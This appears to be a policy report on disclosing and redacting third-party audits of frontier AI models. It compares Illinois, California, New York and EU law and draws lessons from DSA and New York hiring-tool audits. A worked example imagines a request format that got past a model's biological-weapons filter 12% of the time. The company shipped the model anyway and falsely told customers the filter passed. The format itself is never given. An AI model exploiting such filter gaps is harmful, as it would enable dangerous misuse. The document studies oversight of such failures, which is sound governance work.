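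The rest of the report comes out when the seven days end, even if someone has appealed. It marks each gap and gives the ground for withholding the passage, the date the withholding expires, whether the company still disputes that passage, and whether it matters to the conclusions. If a repair is pending, the report also states roughly how severe the problem is, as the nuclear regulator's letters do.

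Outsiders should also be able to challenge a decision to withhold information. Even without having read the withheld text, they can argue that the stated reason doesn't apply to that kind of information. In April 2026, Britain's First-tier Tribunal partly upheld an appeal by a man who represented himself against the Home Office's lawyer. *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) found that the exemptions the Home Office relied on didn't cover the titles of 26 reports by its Extremism Analysis Unit. A journalist could similarly challenge an AI company's claim that the date of an incident is a trade secret.

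A company might still appeal every ruling to gain a month. Restricting what it can do while it waits could make this less attractive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which developers' staff must show that they understand work done largely by AI. If the staff fail, the developer pauses the affected work until it has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. Stopping work over a disputed redaction would usually be excessive, but a company could reasonably be barred from citing an audit in its advertising, or to justify releasing a model, while it withholds part of the findings from the public.

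### One disputed paragraph

Suppose an auditor's draft contains this paragraph about a model that a company runs on its own servers: "In March, staff found that requests written in a certain format got past the filter for biological weapons 12% of the time. A repair would have made the model 8% slower. The company released the model in April without the repair and told customers that the filter had passed all its tests." The draft also describes the format.

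On day 14 the company asks the auditor to remove the whole paragraph, claiming that it provides help with weapons and that the 8% figure is a trade secret. The auditor agrees to leave out the format but contests everything else.

The reviewer first decides which ground for withholding applies. The paragraph contains no biology, so it falls under weaknesses in a safeguard. This classification matters because the company would otherwise benefit if the appeal panel ran late. The reviewer then considers each detail separately. An attacker could use the format immediately, so it stays out. He could also use the 12% figure to work out how many attempts he needs, so the report will say "a significant share" until the weakness is repaired. The company argues that a rival could work out the filter's design from the exact loss of speed, which the specialist thinks is possible but unlikely. The reviewer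 substitutes "somewhat slower" because the finding depends on the company's choice of speed over safety, not on the exact number. The dates and the statement to customers fit none of the grounds, so the reviewer restores them.

The ruling comes on day 28, and the company appeals against publishing the sentences about March and April. It argues, with some justification, that announcing a known hole in a model already in use will encourage attackers to look for it. On day 35 the report appears with a note in place of those sentences: "Passage withheld while the company appeals. It affects our conclusion about how the company decides to release models." Readers don't know the finding yet, but they know that it matters and that the panel must decide by day 65.

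The panel rejects the appeal on day 65 because the company could have reduced the danger at any time by installing the repair, which it has now done. The public can now read that the company knew about the weakness, released the model anyway and told its customers that the filter had passed. The auditor confirmed the repair on day 60, so the 12% figure is published on day 90. The format would normally be published the same day, but the auditor has found that it also works on two other companies' models, so the reviewer keeps it redacted until those companies have had time to repair their models.

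The company has kept secret everything an attacker could have used, along with a number that might have helped a rival. It has also delayed publication of the most embarrassing sentences by a month. The delay harms the public, especially if customers are relying on the filter, but it is much shorter than the nine months British voters waited for the Russia report.

### Where the borrowed rules fit badly

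A developer that volunteers for audits can refuse the next one if it dislikes a decision, whereas MI5 can't withdraw from parliamentary oversight. Giving a reviewer binding powers adds another reason to refuse. Some developers might accept such a reviewer to make a favourable report more believable, but those with the most to hide probably wouldn't. The procedure would be much stronger if the law required it. A reviewer of AI audits would also lack the mandate that members of the British committee get from votes in Parliament, and would have to earn trust by publishing the reasons for each ruling as fully as possible.

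The IAEA can say a lot in a short public statement because its inspectors have something definite to measure. They treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and they plan inspections to detect the loss of that much. AI auditors have no comparable unit, so an equally short statement from them would mean much less. It would also be hard to find readers for AI audits who are as suspicious as the IAEA's. The people most motivated to find fault with a developer's full report, and among the best qualified, work for its competitors, and the developer has good reason to keep the report from them. The nuclear regulator's letters reassure people partly because the regulator can order a plant to fix a problem or shut down. An auditor that published the same kind of letter about an AI company would usually have no such power over it.

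Project Zero doesn't need Apple's permission to publish, because it studies products that anyone can buy. An AI auditor sees an internal model only because the company let it in under a contract, so it can't impose a publication deadline after finding a flaw. The contract has to set the deadline before the audit begins, and a company that expects damaging findings will try to keep it out.

In the flu case, the scientists wanted to publish and the people urging caution had nothing to gain from secrecy. In an AI audit, the company warning of danger is often the one the finding would embarrass. A reviewer should therefore be more sceptical of its warnings, but can't dismiss them, because the company may also know better than anyone how its safeguards could fail. Reviewers who are unsure will tend to leave a passage out, since they can release it later but can't recall it once it's public. An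 expiry date on the omission at least forces the company to make its case again, when the model may be obsolete and the danger easier to judge.

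## What do AI laws require audits to disclose, and to whom?

A legislature can impose publication rules that a company would not accept in a contract. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws covering the most advanced AI models, and all four expect developers to publish something about how they manage severe risks. Only Illinois requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, and even Illinois has no clear right to read the auditor's full report.

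### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requirement goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York. The audit rules cover companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which takes a very large training run.

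The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the Act's rules on safety and transparency. The company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that its model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The company must also publish a report with each new model, and it can't make materially false statements about the risks. Because the company writes the framework, it can pass the audit with a weak one as long as it follows it.

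The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't stop a company from replacing an auditor that seems likely to criticise it, or require the company to disclose the change. The public might see only the second auditor's report. Miles Brundage, who runs an auditing research institute called AVERI, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it lacked such a rule.

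The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these details were added in late amendments. The X Radio, a regional news site, reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns from Republican senators, the state's emergency agency, Secure AI and Anthropic, itself a frontier developer.

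In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. These disclosures cover much of what a reader needs, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to say how confident it is, what access the company refused, or whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

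The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI still lacks agreed auditing standards, and the Illinois General Assembly didn't assign anyone to write them, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a proper audit.

The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency in the same period. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act grants that access "with redactions". On the most obvious reading, they see the same version as the public.

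The Attorney General could argue for a fuller copy. The Act allows only "necessary" redactions, and a detail that would help attackers if published might do no harm in a secure government office. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters must have thought the state might sometimes hold one. But they didn't give the state an explicit right to demand one, and a company with something to hide would probably make the state go to court.

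The regulator gets oddly little of the audit, given that the same Act sets up a confidential channel for the company's own risk assessments. Every three months, the company normally has to send the emergency agency a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But the state has no clear right to the secret parts of an independent auditor's report.

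### One redaction under the Illinois rules

Suppose that on 1 October 2028 the company receives a report from an Illinois auditor. The report includes the previous section's disputed paragraph about the faulty filter for biological weapons and what the company told its customers.

The company can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It can't redact information just to avoid embarrassment. Public safety is a good reason to remove the format that gets past the filter, and perhaps the failure rate, but the company has no obvious reason to remove its false assurance to customers. It removes the whole paragraph anyway and publishes the rest by 31 October.

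Whoever redacts information has to describe what kind of information they removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. "Details of a safeguard, withheld for public safety" might be enough. No reviewer checks the redaction, and it has no end date.

The statement to customers may also have broken the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the redacted paragraph would be evidence of that. The Attorney General could seek penalties for both the statement and the improper redaction, but would first have to find out what the paragraph said.

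The next year's auditor might discover that the company had removed a passage without a valid reason. That auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act, which should include the 2028 report, and has to check whether the company followed the redaction rules. It could then report the violation in 2029. This is a useful safeguard, and a company that expects it may redact more carefully. But the finding would come a year late, and the company also gets to redact the 2029 report.

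### California and New York

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2025 draft bill describes annual third-party audits of companies' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), leaves out the audits.

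The final version of New York's RAISE Act also dropped the third-party audit that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states still require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, a developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. If it did use an evaluator, neither law entitles the public or the state to the evaluator's report, so access depends on the contract between the developer and the evaluator.

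California and New York have almost the same redaction rules, word for word, as Illinois. The company must give a reason for each redaction and keep the original for five years. But in California and New York, no auditor compares the redacted and original versions, so the originals are useful mainly if the state investigates.

New York's rules could become stricter without another legislative vote. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets that office consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably make developers publish the terms on which they hire evaluators, including any right to approve the evaluators' text. It is less clear whether a power to require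 more reporting would let the office require an audit.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

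According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model and give them adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption makes sense while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. If the company offered a contract that let it veto the findings, for example, the regulator would have to decide whether that counted as a reasonable effort.

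The AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, gets much more than the Illinois authorities do. Under the code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model with only the redactions that national security law requires. It also sends available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. That limit could matter a lot, because an evaluator's contract with the company may create such a duty.

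The public gets summaries of the company's framework and model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike in the three American states, it doesn't have to justify each omission to readers, but the AI Office can compare the summaries with the originals.

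The European Commission can also investigate a model itself. Under a regulation it adopted in 2026, it can order a company to provide access, and can specify the technical tools and the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation, in force since 10 August, also governs how the Commission selects independent experts. These experts are the only outside examiners under the four laws whom a regulator, rather than the company, chooses.

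The value of these powers depends on the expertise of the people who use them. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that the AI Office needed many more technical specialists, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If nobody at the office can find the weak arguments in an unredacted report, it isn't much better off than the public.

The maximum fines are also much larger in the EU. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum at 3% of a company's global annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois or New York. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and start in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

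| Question | Illinois | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Companies that sign the code need outside evaluators, with two exceptions; the Commission can also order its own evaluation |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one | The developer under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations |
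| Who receives the full report? | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | No rule | No rule | The AI Office gets the developer's full model report, and evaluators' reports if confidentiality allows |
| What does the public get? | A summary and the redacted audit report | Summaries of risk assessments and of evaluators' involvement | The same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
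| What are the grounds for redaction? | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same as in Illinois | The same as in Illinois | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer justify redactions and keep the original? | Yes; it keeps the full audit report while a frontier model is in use and for 5 years after | Yes, for 5 years | Yes, for 5 years | No public justification for each gap; the AI Office has the original model report |
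| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global annual turnover |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

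The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. It creates no legal rules about who chooses the external auditor, who reads the full report, how much the company publishes or what it may redact. A company could settle all of these questions in its own favour, or never hire an auditor, without breaking any law.

OpenAI presented all four of its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, even though under one of them Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. If an agreement like that counts, a company can honour the accord without telling the public much.

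The accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit either. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, which can be a law or a guidance document. But the standard has to require outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's and set comparable rules for reporting incidents. It would be hard to argue that the accord does this, because it lacks enforcement.

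### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information laws are meant to make governments accountable by letting people request records that public bodies hold. But they can also make companies and auditors reluctant to give a regulator sensitive documents, because those documents might become public once the regulator has copies.

All three states exempt certain records from public disclosure. California and New York exempt reports of serious incidents and assessments of risk from the internal use of models. Illinois exempts those too, along with unredacted audit reports and any auditor's notes or working papers that reach the state. This removes one of the best reasons for keeping the full audit report from the regulator, but Illinois still does so.

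California's constitution requires the Legislature to give a reason for limiting public access to official records. To justify its exemptions, the Legislature found that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets. These safety concerns are a sensible reason for secrecy just after an incident. They get weaker once the company has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date.

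A blanket exemption is also hard to challenge. In the British tribunal case about the Home Office's reports, Edward Williams could argue that the exemptions didn't cover titles, and he partly won. Illinois exempts the whole unredacted audit report, including any harmless pages. A journalist who suspects that a company has hidden an embarrassing date can't use a freedom-of-information request to get an official to check. She can complain to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General may not have seen the date either.

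The public will get annual official reports that combine and anonymise information about incidents, not the incident reports themselves. The annual reports start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they won't help a customer decide which company to trust. None of the three laws requires the annual reports to cover audits, although the New York and Illinois agencies can add anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

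In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that companies send to the AI Office under the code. The EU's general law on access to documents lets its institutions withhold a document to protect commercial interests or an audit, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A requester can argue that such an interest exists, but would struggle to make that case for a particular model report without knowing what is in it.

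### What governments keep from each other

Governments can also stop information from reaching other governments. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American AI companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. The institute has no regulation to enforce, so it can't order companies to give it access, and the block stopped even willing companies from giving it early access.

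A government can have decent reasons for a restriction like this. Each extra organisation with early access is another place from which secrets could leak, and a state may not want even an ally to learn what a new model can do in a cyberattack. But the public can easily miss what it loses, because a test that never takes place leaves no report, not even a redacted one with visible gaps. Governments that block outside testers could reduce this problem by announcing which testers they have blocked and for how long, which would reveal very little about any model.

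The European code has a similar weakness, because a company can redact its report to the AI Office where national security law requires it. If the United States classified the results of a cyber test, an American company might have to leave them out. The AI Office could then demand access to the model and run its own test. The company might then have to disobey either the EU or the US government, and the threat of a $300 million fine might not determine which one it obeys.

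California wrote a similar limit into its own law, which doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency buying a model might therefore be able to override some of the state's disclosure rules for that model by requiring secrecy in the contract.

The states' rules on sharing information mostly cover incidents. Officials in California and Illinois can send incident reports to their legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York officials can share them with other governmental entities more generally. None of the three laws provides a way to share an auditor's full findings. If an Illinois auditor found a weakness that probably affected a model sold in Europe, the AI Office might have to learn about it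 from the redacted report on the company's website.

On 13 October, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee incident reporting and standards for containing advanced AI systems. It would keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they thought should eventually become public. The registry would help governments that can't get reports from one another, but it would depend on those same governments being willing to contribute. The proposal also covers incidents, so an auditor's warning about something that hadn't yet gone wrong might not qualify.

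### Can anyone hold the auditor to account?

The three state laws penalize only developers. The Illinois Act's ban on false statements doesn't cover auditors, so an auditor that signs a careless or dishonest report doesn't violate it. The Act also gives the state no power to suspend the auditor or summon it to explain its methods. Two California proposals, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors more directly.

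Illinois may still be able to deter bad audits by penalising the developers that commission them. A developer faces a penalty if it fails to have an audit that meets the Act's requirements, which include a competent auditor and accepted standards. If an audit fell far short, the Attorney General could probably penalise the developer, which gives developers a reason not to hire the least demanding auditor.

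That threat isn't very strong. The Attorney General would have to recognise a bad audit from a redacted report, and would have no clear right to see the working papers. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues guessed one second-level audit might cost. A company could skip a year's audit, pay the fine and be no worse off financially. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine, at least until later violations raised the maximum to $3 million each.

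The auditor has to describe its methods and conflicts of interest in an account that outside experts can read, and the lead auditor is named on the result. But the company publishes the report, and the Act lets the company impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. If the company cuts a paragraph that affects the meaning of the conclusions, those requirements might stop the auditor from telling anyone. The Act's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't cover the auditor, because they are written for employees.

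Evaluators in California and New York have even less to explain under state law, since a developer can describe their involvement in a short summary. The New York State Senate's text preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which could include an evaluator who missed an obvious danger. That right might help the developer in court, but it doesn't give the public any new claim against the evaluator.

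The independent experts whom the European Commission appoints come closest to being accountable in Bovens's sense. The Commission can choose them, decide what they examine, use access to the same model to question their conclusions, and appoint someone else next time. The evaluators whom companies hire under the code are less accountable, because the AI Office can read some of their reports but the company decides whether to hire them again. In both cases, the public relies on the Commission to ask the right questions, and confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can reveal about the answers.

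## Have compulsory published audits of algorithms worked?

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but two older laws already make companies hire outside auditors and publish the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Neither law has much to do with frontier AI, but they show how companies, auditors and regulators behave when audits are compulsory.

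### The European rules

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each must commission and pay for an audit every year. The auditor checks dozens of obligations, from having a contact point for the authorities to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, take a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the platform other services in the past year.

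The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor has to recommend fixes, and the platform has to publish a response.

The European Commission and a national regulator receive the complete reports, while it is unclear whether Illinois gives its own officials as much. The platform must publish its version within three months of receiving the audit. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act lets it remove material that is confidential, would create significant security vulnerabilities, would undermine public security or would harm users. The Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* tells platforms to mark every redaction visibly and give the regulators a specific reason for each one. A platform that claims confidentiality has to show that few people know the information, that publishing it could cause serious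 harm, and that its interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. The Commission can treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

These rules are stricter than those in the three American states. Their main weakness is that the platform must explain its redactions only to the regulators, so an outsider may see a blacked-out paragraph with no explanation.

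### Almost every platform failed

The first audits came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. They total almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist, Holistic AI.

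KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares this round with the next one:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall verdict | 16 | 19 |
| Positive opinions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports in 2024 instead of 16, so the total depends on who reads the reports. An overall verdict also isn't very informative when almost every audited service fails. Compact counted both YouTube's and Booking.com's reports as negative, though by Zornetta's figures YouTube fully met 62 of the 65 obligations that applied to it and Booking.com fully met 33 of 80.

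Auditors also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025, the Commission was extensively investigating X, Facebook and Instagram. X's auditor gave a negative overall verdict because of the investigation, even though it had no negative opinion on any single obligation. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall verdict.

The opinions on single obligations are more useful. In 2025, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told people their decision on a complaint of illegal content and how to challenge it. The reports also show how platforms interpret the law. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first round for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that Facebook counts 72 hours as "timely" when handling users' complaints about its decisions. Its threshold for "frequently" posting illegal content starts at seven infringements in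 a year. Because these numbers are now public, anyone can argue that they are too generous.

The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may reflect real improvement, but the second round included four new services, and two platforms had changed auditors. KPMG, which counted the opinions, is one of the auditors, and its percentages leave out every case in which the auditor reached no conclusion.

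### The questions auditors didn't answer

Zornetta tabulated all 19 reports from the first round, and her figures add up to 1,305 obligations that applied to the platforms. Auditors found full compliance with 1,063 and partial or no compliance with 132. They gave no verdict on the other 110, or about 8%.

In 57 of these cases the auditor found the evidence inconclusive. Booking.com accounted for 30 and the clothing retailer Zalando for 18. Readers can at least tell from these disclaimers that something is missing.

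The remaining 53 are harder to defend. They concern AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, whose auditors declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating. Readers therefore get no independent opinion on the obligations that worry the regulator most. EY skipped 14 for Facebook alone. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen, and an industry group to which all three big firms belong had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for this approach in the Act. EY didn't lack access either, since it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work.

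Auditors were also reluctant to judge the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. KPMG later found that the 2025 round contained no negative opinions about recommender systems, which choose what users see. If auditors still weren't vouching for how those systems work, that improvement may mean only that the platforms' paperwork was better.

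*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four first-round audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It compares how auditors checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems, advertising to children and advertising based on sensitive data, and finds inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors mostly used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to confirm that it works. These techniques suit a ledger, which normally works the same way from one day to the next, better than a recommender system, which changes with its users.

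Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and watch what the platform shows them. They cite earlier research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have been misinformed about why it chose those videos.

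### Redactions, requests and fines

Platforms redacted less than campaigners had feared, at least in the risk assessments they publish alongside their audits. The DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) describes blacked-out blocks of text in TikTok's and X's assessments, but most of the others seemed complete or had no marked omissions. The platforms may have been open, or the assessments may have been too vague to contain anything worth hiding.

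Delay was a bigger problem for one journalist, who asked the Commission in September 2023 for X's first risk assessment. The Commission refused. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist complained that "key parts" were missing. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* called the refusal maladministration, because the Commission had presumed that the whole report was secret without assessing which parts were sensitive. The Commission says it checks platforms' redactions and the reasons for them.

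It is hard to tell how regulators used the audits. A Commission official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations. Three investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with a €120 million fine for X for breaching transparency rules. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, so an audit is at most background information.

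The Commission doesn't need a published audit to fine a platform. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu hadn't published any audit report by December 2025.

The public has also struggled to use the reports. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built an AI tool to search them. Public criticism hasn't obviously changed the platforms' own reports. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, compared the risk assessments from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

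### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit mainly reports an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

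This standard is far more precise than "systemic risk", but auditors still have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can also exclude data from particular periods if it discloses that it did so.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for published audits and notices to candidates. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

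Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't cover it, or not posted the audit, and the students could not have known.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then reviewed how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one.

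City officials had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed a tool nor posted an audit. An agency that waits for complaints will rarely hear about these employers, because rejected candidates can't complain about software they don't know was used. The city has since promised improvements.

### Standards, payment or enforcement?

Critics of both regimes usually blame vague standards, auditors who depend on their clients for money, or regulators who don't act on what they read. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

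Vague standards explain a lot of what went wrong in Europe. The same audit firms, paid in the same way, were willing to fail platforms on rules that were easy to check. But on the open-ended duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, they mostly checked whether the platform had a process. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that only X received any negative opinion on these duties. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one.

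The auditors could have done more to fill the gap. For Facebook, EY used the Act's wording as its standard and added the company's own definitions where there were any. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY wouldn't give opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires large platforms to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting when users chose it. EY didn't mention this as a problem in its reports.

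FTI audited X under the same vague law and still reached conclusions. It applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions, and found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected the risks. FTI wasn't infallible, since it passed X on giving researchers access to public data while the Commission was accusing X of failing to do so. But its audit showed that an auditor willing to be wrong can interpret an unclear rule. Albert suspects that the big firms held back partly because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed.

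The evidence that payment biases auditors is weaker. Every platform pays its auditor, so there is no comparison group, and the auditors still gave most of their clients negative reports. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the big audit firms already had business relationships with the platforms, which may have made the firms more lenient, but nobody has shown that it did.

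A company's power to choose its auditor seems to matter more than the fee. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the next round. BDO belongs to the same industry group as the big three and, as X could have predicted, gave no conclusions on matters under investigation. AliExpress, the only other platform to switch, made the opposite change, replacing KPMG with FTI. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but X's shows how easily a company can replace a critical auditor without breaking any rule. Illinois has also left companies free to do this.

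In New York, the problem was mainly enforcement. The law had a formula, but the city rarely checked who was following it, and a separate review found 17 times as many potential violations as the city had. The Commission, by contrast, has investigated and fined platforms. Its narrower failure is that, by the end of 2025, it still hadn't said whether auditors may skip the matters it is investigating.

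### From platforms to dangerous findings

Some of these lessons apply easily to frontier AI because they don't involve secrets. A student can check whether a company has posted an audit without seeing anything hazardous, but she would need an official list of the companies that must have one to know whether a missing audit breaks the rules. A regulator can also announce in advance that auditors must reach conclusions on matters under investigation. This would be especially important after a serious AI incident, when an auditor might otherwise stay silent on the questions the public most wants answered.

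The record on redaction is much less reassuring than it looks. Information like Facebook's definition of "timely" can't help anyone build a weapon, so platforms had few dangerous details to remove and few believable excuses for removing embarrassing ones. AI developers will have many dangerous details to remove, which will give them believable excuses for removing embarrassing ones too. The European rule that regulators get the complete report is therefore more valuable for AI than it has been for platforms.

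Outsiders also found many of the weaknesses in Europe's audits by testing the platforms themselves. Anyone can open a Facebook account and check whether a setting stays the way they left it, and researchers can create TikTok accounts that never comment. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, so a superficial audit of one could go unnoticed for years.

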